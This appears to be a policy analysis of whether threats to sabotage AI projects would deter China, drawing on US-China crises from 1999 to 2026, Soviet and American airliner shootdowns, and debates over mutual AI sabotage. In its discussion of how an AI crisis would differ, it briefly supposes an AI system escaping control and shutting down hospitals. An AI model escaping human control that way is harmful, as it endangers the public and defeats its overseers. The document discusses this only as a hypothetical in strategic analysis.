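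China's foreign ministry accused Washington of breaking the two sides' common understandings and promised "necessary measures", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry asked for consultations and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

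Beijing could easily have carried out this threat. After Busan it had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to end on November 27 unless China extended it. Instead of letting the ban return, Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). On November 24, eight days after the chip rules, China extended the suspension to January 27, 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026).

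A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) called the extension a sign of "goodwill and flexibility". The extension was also short, and analysts cited in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) noted that it roughly matches the trade truce, which runs until January 10. Beijing therefore kept the threat of renewed controls for the next round of bargaining. It also never lifted a separate ban on sales to American military users.

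The new rules may also have hurt less than Beijing's protests suggest. Stan notes that Chinese companies can still rent computing power inside the United States. After the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy with a license, because it was building up its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Beijing may also have retaliated without announcing it. American officials were complaining about slow shipments of rare-earth magnets, but they had made similar complaints before the November rules.

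Beijing kept talking in 2026, whereas it suspended several dialogues in 1999 and 2022. One likely reason is that the 2026 disputes were about technology and money, while the Belgrade bombing had killed Chinese citizens and Pelosi's visit concerned Taiwan. Beijing also wanted concessions from the 2026 talks, including lower tariffs and a longer truce. It might still cancel military talks in a dispute over Taiwan, even if it keeps negotiating on trade during a dispute over chips.

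### The 2014 indictments and the 2015 accord

In an earlier technology dispute, the US Justice Department charged five PLA officers in May 2014 with hacking American companies and a labor union to steal information useful to Chinese competitors. The Chinese foreign ministry called the charges fabricated that day and suspended the two countries' cyber working group, which had first met less than a year before. Within days, Beijing also announced security reviews for important technology products sold in China, which threatened American suppliers.

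The Obama administration accepted that governments spy on each other for national security, but objected to stealing secrets to help companies. Chinese officials had reasons to find this distinction self-serving. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked documents showing extensive American surveillance, and two months before the indictments, newspapers reported that the NSA had broken into the networks of Huawei, China's leading telecom company.

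In the summer of 2015, American officials told reporters that they were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies that profited from hacking. Xi was about to make a state visit, and in September he sent Meng Jianzhu, the Politburo member responsible for domestic security, to Washington for several days of negotiations. On September 25, Xi and Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They also agreed on a new ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, which replaced the working group after a gap of about 16 months.

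This is probably the best example of Beijing yielding to an American threat in cyberspace. Washington named a specific kind of hacking, threatened a penalty it had not yet imposed, and let Xi present the result as a mutual promise without requiring Beijing to admit anything.

It is less clear how much the accord changed. The security company FireEye reported in *Red Line Drawn* (2016) that successful intrusions by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen sharply, starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. FireEye credited Xi's military reforms as well as public exposure and American pressure. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of violating the agreement, so the restraint lasted at most about three years.

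### Accusations of sabotage and spying

China now makes public hacking accusations in much the same form as American ones. In 2022 it accused the NSA of hacking a university in Xi'an that does military research. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said had worked for the NSA and attacked computer systems during the Asian Winter Games. That October the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps China's standard time. The 2025 accusations came within days of the two most heated periods of the trade war. They may have been part of Beijing's response, although Chinese officials presented them as separate investigations.

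Outsiders can seldom check China's claims of American hacking, and American agencies rarely discuss them. The Snowden documents make it plausible that some are true. Outsiders know even less about what Beijing does in secret after it discovers an American intrusion, so a list of its responses based on public sources will overstate how often it only complains.

The most serious American accusation concerns a group that Microsoft named Volt Typhoon in 2023. In February 2024 American security agencies said that the group, working for the Chinese state, had broken into networks in the communications, energy, transportation and water sectors, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. They judged that it wanted to be able to disrupt these services in a major crisis or war, because the targets had little value for ordinary spying. Their advisory described preparations but no damage.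 Chinese authorities denied any role and published reports claiming that American agencies had invented the story.

In April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed American sources, reported that at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The remarks were reportedly vague, but the Americans present took them as a tacit admission and a warning. Beijing has never confirmed the remarks.

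If the Americans understood correctly, Beijing was using hidden access as a deterrent. This was an awkward signal because the Americans had to discover the access themselves and wait more than a year for a hint of its purpose. Meanwhile, Beijing's public denials implied that it was not sending a signal.

### In kind, elsewhere or only in words

These disputes show some regularity in how Beijing chooses a response:

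| American action | China's main known response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Tariffs, April 2025 | Equal tariffs and rare-earth controls | In kind and in another domain |
| Chip controls, December 2024 | Ban on exporting several metals | In another domain |
| Affiliates rule, September 2025 | Similar rules for rare earths | Same method, different goods |
| Indictments, May 2014 | Suspended talks and reviewed technology products | In another domain |
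| Copying accusations, September 2026 | Denial and a conditional threat | Words |
| Rules on remote chip access, November 2026 | Protest and a conditional threat | Words, as of late November |

Beijing has retaliated in kind where it has tools similar to those of the United States. It can't usefully deny advanced chips to a country that designs the best ones, so it restricts minerals. If Washington threatened a Chinese AI project, Beijing might therefore restrict shipments of magnets or drone parts rather than target an American data center. Those restrictions could affect companies that have nothing to do with AI.

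Evidence from economic disputes largely supports assumption 3. China carried out most of its threats in 2025, announced most of its measures openly and suspended many of them when it got a deal. The November 2026 rules are a partial exception, because Beijing threatened a response and then extended a concession. It may still retaliate if the talks planned for Miami in December go badly. An official who relied on China's statements would have correctly predicted its behavior in October 2025 but, so far, not in November 2026.

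Economic measures are also unusually easy to limit. A ministry can announce a tariff with a starting date, grant exceptions and suspend it for a year. The Volt Typhoon intrusions came with no such terms, and nobody outside the Chinese government knows what would cause Beijing to use the access it gained or how far it would go.

The affiliates rule is the main evidence against assumption 2. American officials may have meant it as a technical fix for a loophole, but Chinese leaders saw it, along with other new restrictions, as a breach of what the two sides had settled in Madrid. Trump in turn called China's October controls "a real surprise", although Beijing says it had given notice. Both governments had published their rules in full, and their negotiators had met less than a month before. Neither would have those advantages when interpreting a secret intrusion into a data center.

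## How much can past crises tell us about a crisis over AI?

Past crises are a reasonable guide to how Beijing behaves in the first hours of a dispute, when it is working out what happened and whom to blame, but a poorer guide to how a crisis over AI would end. The record is short, mostly American, and weighted toward crises that went badly. Some of the behavior is also not especially Chinese, since American and Soviet leaders gave false accounts after their own accidents. An unanswered call should barely change anyone's estimate of what China will do next, though Americans tend to take it as a bad sign.

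### A small and lopsided record

The evidence on how Beijing responds to accidents with American forces comes mainly from two cases, Belgrade in 1999 and Hainan in 2001. Both times, Beijing publicly blamed the United States within a day. But even a government that did this only half the time would have a one-in-four chance of doing it in both cases. The statistical studies cover many more disputes, but they count uses of force, not first-day statements or unanswered calls.

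Historians and journalists also tend to choose cases in which something went wrong. Chinese fighters intercepted American planes dozens of times in the months before the Hainan collision, but nearly everything written about those interceptions concerns the one that killed a pilot. If Beijing took an American call and that resolved the matter, both governments had reasons to keep it quiet. General Milley's October 2020 call became public only the following year. The hotlines have therefore probably worked more often than is publicly known.

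The same record may also make crises look safer than they are. No crisis between China and the United States since the Korean War has ended in open war, so nobody knows how Beijing would treat American calls in the days before such a war.

Simulations partly make up for the shortage of Chinese accounts. The Quincy Institute based its crisis manual largely on more than 15 years of simulations and discussions with Chinese scholars, former officials and retired officers. The US Defense Intelligence Agency and Pacific Command paid for the project, and a Beijing foundation with ties to the PLA led the Chinese side. The Chinese participants can explain reasoning that doesn't appear in any released Chinese archive. But they are not Xi, they face no consequences for mistakes, and they know that Americans are taking notes.

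China has also changed a great deal between crises. Mao entered the Korean War without nuclear weapons or diplomatic relations with Washington, while Xi has both and a far stronger navy. The Quincy Institute thinks Chinese crisis decisions have probably become somewhat quicker and better coordinated since 2001. Well-informed Chinese contacts say that civilian leaders can now probably watch live video from the scene of an incident, and that some urgent intelligence goes directly to top leaders. If so, the delays of 2001 are a poor guide to the next crisis, and the cases since 2020 deserve more weight. That leaves an even smaller sample, and the longest silence in it, in 2022, probably had little to do with missing information.

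### Is the behavior distinctively Chinese?

On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from New York to Seoul. All 269 people aboard died. Martynov (1992), in *The South Korean Passenger Aircraft Incident (1983)*, used Soviet archives to trace how Moscow's story changed. That day, Moscow instructed its embassies to tell Washington and Tokyo that an unidentified plane had ignored Soviet fighters and flown on toward the Sea of Japan, and that searchers had found signs of a possible crash. The next day, TASS, the state news agency, published a version that left out the signs of a crash.

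On September 6 Moscow announced that a fighter had carried out an order to "stop the flight", and it held American leaders entirely responsible. The American embassy's cable, published as the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, called this an effective admission. Soviet authorities had acted similarly in April 1978, when they forced another stray Korean airliner to land and at first denied knowing where it was, according to The Press' *South Korea claims ‘third nation’ shot down jumbo* (1983). China was more forthcoming in 2001. It acknowledged the collision the same day, though it gave a doubtful account of the cause.

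Washington's response to the 1983 airliner shootdown looks much like Beijing's after the Belgrade bombing. By Martynov's account, a senior American diplomat told the Soviet embassy on the first day that the attack was deliberate, and Secretary of State George Shultz told reporters the same half an hour later. President Reagan called the attack a crime against humanity, and his administration planned to halt talks on several agreements with Moscow. An early intelligence message, the State Department's *Telegram From the National Security Agency*, had been worded more cautiously, stating that a missile firing "may represent hostile action" against the airliner.

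The UN Security Council's *2471st Meeting* (1983) records that the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, played a recording of the Soviet pilots and said that the one who fired had not mentioned any warning shots. In fact, he had told his controllers that he had flashed his lights and fired a cannon burst. He had also reported that the airliner's lights were on, though Moscow kept denying that they were. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that American intelligence soon found the story more complicated than Reagan's charge that the Soviets had knowingly killed civilians. Like Beijing in 1999, Washington was right about who had fired but claimed to know more about the motive than it did.

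This complicates one of the Quincy Institute's findings. In its simulations, Chinese players tended to ask who was to blame and to argue from moral principles, while Americans concentrated on solving the problem. But in September 1983, just after an airliner was destroyed, Americans behaved more like the Chinese players. The difference between the players may partly reflect which side feels wronged.

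Five years later, the United States shot down an airliner itself. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, destroyed Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The timeline in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Downs Iran Airliner; 290 Dead* (1988) shows that the Pentagon first reported shooting down an Iranian F-14 fighter. Reagan heard the same at 4:52 a.m., after the White House situation room had waited for something better than the first sketchy reports. About five hours later, he learned that the plane was apparently an airliner.

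That day Reagan expressed deep regret but called the shooting a "proper defensive action". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the airliner had been outside its usual corridor and descending toward the ship, and that electronic signals had suggested it was an F-14. Crowe also criticized Iran for letting the airliner take off during a battle. John Buche, a State Department official at the time, recalls in ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014) that the government was in "full damage-control mode".

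The airliner had been climbing inside its corridor and had not sent a military signal. The Pentagon admitted this in August but cleared the captain, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains one of the mistakes. The ship's computer had given the airliner a new tracking number and reassigned the old one to an American jet. When the captain asked about the old number, the crew described the jet instead of the airliner. The captain of a nearby American ship had concluded that the aircraft was an airliner, but he assumed the *Vincennes* had better information and did not speak up. As in Belgrade, a correct doubt did not reach the people who needed to hear it.

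In 1988, the United States admitted the basic fact within a day but took more than six weeks to withdraw false details that made its crew look better. It has been slower since. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed scores of children. An initial American military inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible, but President Trump said in June that it might never be known who was at fault (Pamuk and Singh, 2026, *Trump says it may never be known who was at fault*). Four months after the strike, the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings (Associated Press, 2026, *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren 4 months ago*). The two American cases differ from each other about as much as either differs from China's conduct in 2001.

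Early accusations, self-serving first reports and suspended talks are therefore common among large military powers, and an American planner should expect them from Washington too. Refusing calls from senior officials for days or months is the habit most likely to be distinctively Chinese. Soviet leaders were no more candid, but they did use their hotline with Washington.

### What an unanswered call is worth

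American leaders tend to treat Chinese silence early in a crisis as hostile or obstructive, according to the Quincy Institute. But the silence may mean only that Chinese leaders are still deciding what to say. If Beijing stays silent in almost any case, its silence carries little information under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that Beijing plans to escalate and a 90 percent chance that it is undecided. Suppose also that Beijing stays silent on the first day 90 percent of the time when it is undecided, and 95 percent of the time when it plans to escalate. In 1,000 such crises, it would plan to escalate in 100 and be silent in 95 of those. It would be undecided in 900 and silent in 810. The official would therefore meet silence 905 times, and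 escalation would follow in 95 of them:

0.95 × 0.10 ÷ (0.95 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105

A day without an answer should raise the official's estimate from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. Even an official who started at 50 percent should move only to about 51. The change is small because it depends on the ratio between the two rates of silence, and 95 to 90 is close to even.

| What happens on the first day | Chance if undecided | Chance if planning to escalate | Estimate moves from 10% to |
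|---|---|---|---|
| No answer, when Beijing seldom answers | 90% | 95% | 10.5% |
| An answer, when Beijing seldom answers | 10% | 5% | 5.3% |
| No answer, when Beijing usually answers unless it plans to escalate | 20% | 95% | 34.5% |

With the original pair of numbers, a reply is much more informative than silence, because it roughly halves the estimate. With the last pair, silence more than triples the estimate, so an unanswered call would be a real warning, but only because Beijing had usually answered before.

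The example leaves out at least one possibility, that Beijing has already decided and only wants to punish Washington diplomatically. China did not answer American calls in 2022 and 2023, and it did not attack American forces. Allowing for this possibility would make silence on the first day even less alarming. A long silence would also be less ominous than it looks, because indecision becomes a less plausible explanation after a week but punishment does not.

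The 95 percent figure is the least supported, because Beijing was not planning to attack the United States in any recent case. Beijing said a great deal before the wars of 1950, 1962 and 1979. If it would also talk more than usual before escalating a crisis over AI, the true figure could be below 90 percent, in which case silence would be slightly reassuring.

### How an AI crisis would differ

The United States and China have not yet had a serious crisis over AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* finds too little evidence to assess empirically even the narrower question of how AI affects the incentive to strike first. Lessons from past crises have to be adjusted for at least five ways in which a crisis over AI would differ.

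1. Private companies would be among the main actors. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, notes that they lead the development of advanced AI and may not want what their governments want. In 2001 each president commanded the forces involved, but a company might hide an accident from its own government or contradict it in public. This makes the old pattern a worse guide. It may also make Beijing look more stubborn than it would be, because party leaders could disown a company's false story more easily than that of a pilot they had declared a martyr.

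2. There would be no disputed territory and no visible troops. In the Quincy Institute's simulations, one of the first things Chinese leaders want to know is how close an event was to Chinese territory. The institute also finds that they tend to treat American military movements as more credible signals than diplomatic messages. Neither habit helps much when a model is running on rented servers in several countries, so the old pattern is again a worse guide. The error could go either way. Beijing would have fewer clues to American intentions, but the Chinese writers who rule out compromise are mostly thinking of territory and national unity, and AI is neither.

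3. Nobody might be sure who was responsible. This makes past behavior a better guide to the first day, when Beijing has tended to assign blame before the facts are in. With less evidence, leaders would lean even more on what they already suspected. A false account might also last longer than it did in 1983, when intercepted radio traffic helped push Moscow into an admission within a week. Lonergan points out that even a model's own engineers have trouble explaining why it produced a particular result, and that companies keep much of the relevant information secret.

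4. Progress in AI cannot be handed back like an aircraft. China sent the EP-3's crew home and let the plane leave in pieces, which restored most of what the Americans had lost. A company that has trained a stronger model still has it after the talks end, and a thief who returns stolen model weights can keep a copy. Delay was also cheap in 2001, but in a race for superintelligence, a lost week might cost one side its chance to catch up. The old pattern is a much worse guide here, and makes a patient, ambiguous settlement look easier than it would be.

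5. The same accident could harm both countries at once. American bombs hit a Chinese embassy in 1999, but an AI system that had escaped everyone's control might shut down hospitals in both countries on the same day. That makes the old pattern a worse guide, and probably too gloomy a one. Beijing did take Milley's call in 2020, when it was afraid of a war itself. Still, it was slow to talk to South Korea after North Korea's nuclear test in 2016, which was hardly good news for China either.

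Lonergan recommends starting from research on deterrence in cyberspace, which, like AI, involves secrecy, private companies and civilian technology. Hacking disputes match an AI crisis better than the Taiwan Strait or EP-3 crises on the first three of these differences. But outsiders know least about what either government did in these disputes, or what it told the other in private.

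## Would threats to sabotage AI projects deter Beijing?

A threat to sabotage a Chinese AI project would probably worry Beijing, but its past behavior gives little reason to expect it to halt the project and admit inspectors. MAIM looks more plausible when Beijing makes the threat, because Beijing usually limits its retaliation and ends it when it chooses. Many published criticisms of MAIM would apply to any countries, because they are about how AI develops, how well spies can follow it and how much sabotage can achieve.

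### Who would threaten whom?

Most writers on MAIM imagine that the United States leads in AI and China threatens to stop it. Delaney puts rough probabilities on the three claims behind that case: 70 percent that China would expect American superintelligence to cost it nearly all its power, 60 percent that it would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and 60 percent that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, they give:

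0.70 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 0.25

Delaney therefore estimates about a one-in-four chance that MAIM will slow AI development by six months or more. Past crises are mainly useful for judging the second of the three figures behind this estimate. The first is a guess about what Chinese leaders will come to believe, and the third is about Washington.

If the countries swap places, the last figure becomes the chance that Beijing backs down. If 30 percent seemed more realistic than 60 given Beijing's record, and the other two figures stayed the same, the result would fall to about 13 percent.

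RAND researchers have studied a related question, whether a country would attack to stop a rival from gaining a lasting advantage. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the conditions that make such attacks more or less likely. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies them to three scenarios. It finds that war is improbable, but that a country is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. MAIM usually assumes the opposite, that the country falling behind will strike. If RAND is right and the United States develops AGI first, Beijing has more reason to fear an attack than Washington does.

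Rendall and colleagues also doubt that either country would go to war with a nuclear power over a computer project that looks harmless. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not end the rival's program. James Fearon argues in Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear forces could survive even superintelligence. His argument gives Beijing another reason to wait.

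Rendall and colleagues think war could become more likely if there were clear evidence that a rival's AI had begun improving itself rapidly, or if a crisis arose over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney likewise thinks attacks on American AI facilities would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun. China's restraint in past Taiwan crises is somewhat reassuring, but none of those crises involved a war with the United States.

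### Red lines that both sides can see

Before its major wars, China usually announced what it would not accept, which supports assumption 1, that Beijing states its red lines clearly. But clear warnings are only one of the things deterrence needs. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, compares MAIM with seven conditions for successful deterrence. China's record bears on only some of them:

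| Condition | Abecassis's doubt | What China's record adds |
|---|---|---|
| The rival cannot do the forbidden thing without crossing the red line | AI takes over AI research gradually | Nothing |
| The threatening state can see a violation | Even developers cannot predict a new model's abilities | Beijing guards its plans closely |
| It can state the line clearly | The proposed line is imprecise | Beijing's clearest warnings were about lines on maps |
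| It is able to carry out the threat | Sabotage probably only delays a project | Nothing |
| It is willing to carry it out | Open attacks risk a wider conflict | Beijing often acts on its threats, within limits |
| The threatened cost outweighs the gain | The gain could be global dominance | Beijing has conceded little under pressure |
| The target weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition could outweigh caution | Beijing settled its 2025 trade dispute |

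The proposed red line is fully automated AI research, and Abecassis thinks it comes too late. A company could switch an AI system from ordinary programming to research that produces a decisive weapon, perhaps before any rival noticed. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that a leading state could advance in small steps, none of which looked serious enough to justify an attack. Rendall and colleagues think we may already be seeing the early stages of AI speeding up its own development, since coding agents now do so much of the engineering.

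Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would be enough time to intervene. If that time proved too short, they say, inspections could support an earlier red line. This disagreement is about the speed of AI progress, so Chinese history can't settle it.

Whether Washington could detect a Chinese violation depends more on China. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor measures of progress because a better algorithm can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that cost far less than its American rivals. Arnold also thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate because China's counterintelligence services face few legal limits and leading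 companies have close ties to the state.

Washington might miss a Chinese breakthrough, or it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that China was racing to superintelligence. Arnold fears that each government would then feel pressure to attack first because it expected the other to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer, correctly, that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. But their plan still needs better visibility than either government has now. They want the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, because a threat tied to a red line works only if the threatening state can already tell when a rival has crossed it.

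They also argue that a rival that fortifies its data centers and refuses inspections will have confirmed its belligerent intentions. But Washington could learn very little from a Chinese refusal, because Beijing is habitually secretive and would probably close even a peaceful project to inspectors.

Barnett and Scher also point out that AI companies would need security strong enough to stop thieves from spreading dangerous models, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and disable their projects. Chinese security officials seem unlikely to accept that vulnerability.

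When Beijing makes the threat, Washington's main problem is deciding whether to believe it. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that were followed by little action, so American officials might mistake a real one for a bluff. Delaney answers that China could show it was serious by escalating gradually. That might work, but China would have to carry out an attack before Washington was convinced.

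### Sabotage as a message

Hendrycks and Khoja hope that early sabotage would work as a message. For that to happen, Chinese leaders would have to recognize the sabotage, blame the right country, connect it to the right project and believe that it was limited. This assumes that Beijing reads American signals as Washington means them (assumption 2) and that it can tell an accident from an attack (assumption 4). The record weakens both assumptions. Beijing misread even a published export rule in 2025, and it assigned blame for the accidents of 1999 and 2001 before it could have known the cause.

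The two sides may also rank the same act differently. MAIM's example ladder puts covert sabotage just above spying, while the PLA ladder that Johnston describes puts an attack on information systems above troop movements. An American official could approve an act that seemed mild, and a Chinese commander could think it was preparation for something much larger. But PLA authors disagree about how escalatory cyberattacks are, so the commander might also see it as minor.

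A government that sabotages a Chinese AI project must also decide whether to admit it. Wildeford and Delaney expect advanced AI to make it easier for a government to disguise its attacks as someone else's. Even if anonymous sabotage can discourage a project, as Hendrycks and Khoja maintain, a government that hides its role cannot tell Beijing which line it crossed or how to prevent the next attack, and claiming responsibility invites public retaliation.

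### Would China carry out its threats?

The record best supports assumption 3, that Beijing carries out its threats but limits them. It shelled islands, fired missiles into the sea and restricted mineral exports without starting a war with the United States. However, China is not known to have attacked important facilities on American soil, which it would be expected to do under the usual version of MAIM.

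Wildeford and Delaney doubt that Beijing would sabotage American AI projects. They note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to show that vague red lines can deter. If that threat deters China from attacking the American power grid, it might also deter China from sabotaging a valuable American data center. The example would then count against MAIM as well as for it.

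Beijing might also hold back because it expects to catch up without sabotage. Delaney suggests that China could follow closely behind the leader, partly by stealing models, and so never face a gap large enough to justify an attack. In September 2026, American agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American models, which might be one way to keep up, although Beijing denies wrongdoing. A defender of MAIM who answered Wildeford and Delaney online suggested that stealing a model is itself a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap. If so, China is most likely to carry out MAIM by stealing models, which would alarm Americans less than other forms of sabotage.

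Sabotage also might not achieve enough. Abecassis notes that developers can restore an earlier version of a model, and that even Stuxnet probably damaged only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the simulations Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects but didn't stop them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI facilities on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

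Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined rival. Defending against sabotage diverts money and effort from research, and a series of small attacks shows how seriously other countries take the danger. This claim is more modest than the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where rivals disable a threatening project before it succeeds. A delay might still be valuable, but Beijing would fear it less than having its project disabled.

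Critics also say that governments see AI training as legitimate and attacks on data centers as unacceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect these norms to change, and argue that seeking total dominance is aggression and that sabotage in response is self-defense. Chinese leaders have used similar reasoning, calling their attacks on India and Vietnam defensive counterattacks. That history makes a Chinese threat somewhat more believable, but Scobell worries that such reasoning makes war more likely.

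### Would China stop its own project?

Assumption 6, that Beijing backs down when offered a way out, is the weakest part of the case for threatening China. In a RAND critique that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr point out that halting an AI program leaves a country about as badly off as losing the program to sabotage. The country may as well continue and hope to escape the attack.

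Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out how supporters of a race see the choice:

| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 |

Only the order of the numbers matters. A country that ranks the outcomes this way will race, because it does better by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this ranking because racing raises the chance of a catastrophe that would also harm the winner, and they think carefully designed deterrence might help avoid a race. But Chinese leaders who accepted the ranking would be hard to deter. If they believed that American companies were still racing, they would expect the worst outcome from stopping, and sabotage could hardly make it worse.

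Beijing would therefore need to see the Americans stop too. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats will lead both countries toward inspections that make this possible. They argue that few governments would accept a voluntary halt they could not enforce. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to sabotage American projects would probably also agree to limit its own, but finds it difficult to see how Washington could bind itself not to use superintelligence against the Chinese government.

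The most encouraging precedent is the 2015 hacking accord, which Beijing accepted under threat of sanctions. Beijing might accept a similar mutual promise not to fully automate AI research. But the accord had no inspectors, and China's restraint did not last. If China broke a promise about AI and no one noticed for even a few months, its project might be complete by then.

Beijing could save face by citing safety as its reason for stopping an AI project. Delaney suggests that Washington might attribute a slowdown to its own safety concerns rather than admit that it had given in to Chinese threats. Xi could do the same, since he has already warned publicly that AI might escape human control. In earlier crises, Beijing preferred endings that it could describe as its own decision, and safety would let it do so here. An open American ultimatum would make that explanation harder to use.

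The record is more favorable to AI deterrence plans if China is the saboteur, because Beijing repeatedly scaled back its own pressure in the Taiwan crises, though in 1995 it did so only briefly.

### Is there a less threatening plan?

Some critics think that even a successful version of MAIM would be too dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under mutual threats of sabotage as high, but the risk of losing control of AI as only medium. Mazarr objects that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first.

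Under Mazarr's proposed "Resilient Equilibrium", both countries would watch each other closely, keep up in AI, protect their data centers and essential services, and formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also calls for AI companies and their suppliers to be able to withstand an attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, giving each country time to adapt. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that if both sides hide and fortify their projects, each will panic about what the other is doing.

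Parts of Mazarr's plan would suit Beijing better than MAIM. Chinese negotiators tend to want agreement on principles first, and a pledge not to attack would fit that preference. Beijing would also have little objection to protecting its own data centers. But a well-protected Chinese AI program could worry Washington, much as China's military buildup after 1996 did.

### Chinese views of AI and deterrence

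There is little sign of Chinese participation in the debate over MAIM. None of the critics whom Hendrycks and Khoja answer writes from China. Chinese analysts may well have discussed the plan in Chinese or in private, so their apparent absence doesn't imply agreement or indifference. Chinese experts' public writing is mostly about related subjects.

The most relevant commentary comes from CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". As AI becomes more autonomous and harder to understand, governments may be unable to distinguish a malfunction or unintended escalation from a deliberate attack. The commentary concludes that Washington and Beijing should keep talking about AI safety even while they compete. The warning is also a good argument against MAIM, which would give governments more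 reason to suspect an attack when a system fails.

In *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, Bresnick (2024) reports a related worry among Chinese military experts, who expect AI to make it harder for Beijing to control military crises and benefit from them. PLA ideas about war control depend on China being able to decide how far a conflict goes. Experts who doubt that it can should be wary of a standoff in which either side might sabotage the other at any time. However, Bresnick also describes Beijing as taking more military risks under Xi.

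Resentment of American technology controls could affect how Beijing understands a threat. Xiao's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, another text from the Tsinghua center, lists export controls, investment screening and restrictions on technology transfer, all imposed "in the name of safeguarding national security". A Chinese official who resented these measures could easily see a threat against automated AI research as another attempt to hold China back. American assurances that the threat concerned only the most dangerous projects might not help much, since Washington has given similar assurances about its chip controls.

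Chinese experts may also be less afraid of American superintelligence than MAIM assumes. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking agree that experts there see a gradual competition, in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney writes that influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. A government that doesn't expect a sudden defeat has less reason to sabotage anyone, but also less reason to halt its own work, which it would probably regard as ordinary development. These views could change quickly as models improve.

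Official statements are more welcoming toward cooperation. MIRI traces China's willingness to engage on global AI governance back to at least 2017, but it compiled its list of statements to show that willingness, so the list contains few that point the other way. The scholars who write in English for foreign readers are similarly likely to favor dialogue. Their views are good evidence that some people in Beijing worry about mistaken attacks, but poor evidence of how common that worry is among PLA commanders or the few people who advise Xi in a crisis.

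### A data center fails

Suppose a large data center in northern China suddenly stops working and loses a training run. Washington has said it will not tolerate fully automated AI research in China, and Beijing knows that American officials suspect this site of doing it. Nobody in Beijing knows whether a fault or an attack caused the failure.

| Time since failure | What past behavior suggests | What MAIM requires |
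|---|---|---|
| 0–12 hours | The operator's first report protects the operator | Engineers find the cause and report it honestly |
| 12–24 hours | Beijing accuses Washington if the failure is public, and probably stays silent if it is not | Beijing connects an attack to the right project and red line, or recognizes a fault |
| 24–48 hours | American calls probably wait | The two governments discuss terms |
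| 48–72 hours | Beijing suspends some talks or prepares economic restrictions | If this was an attack, Beijing pauses the project and Washington stops escalating |

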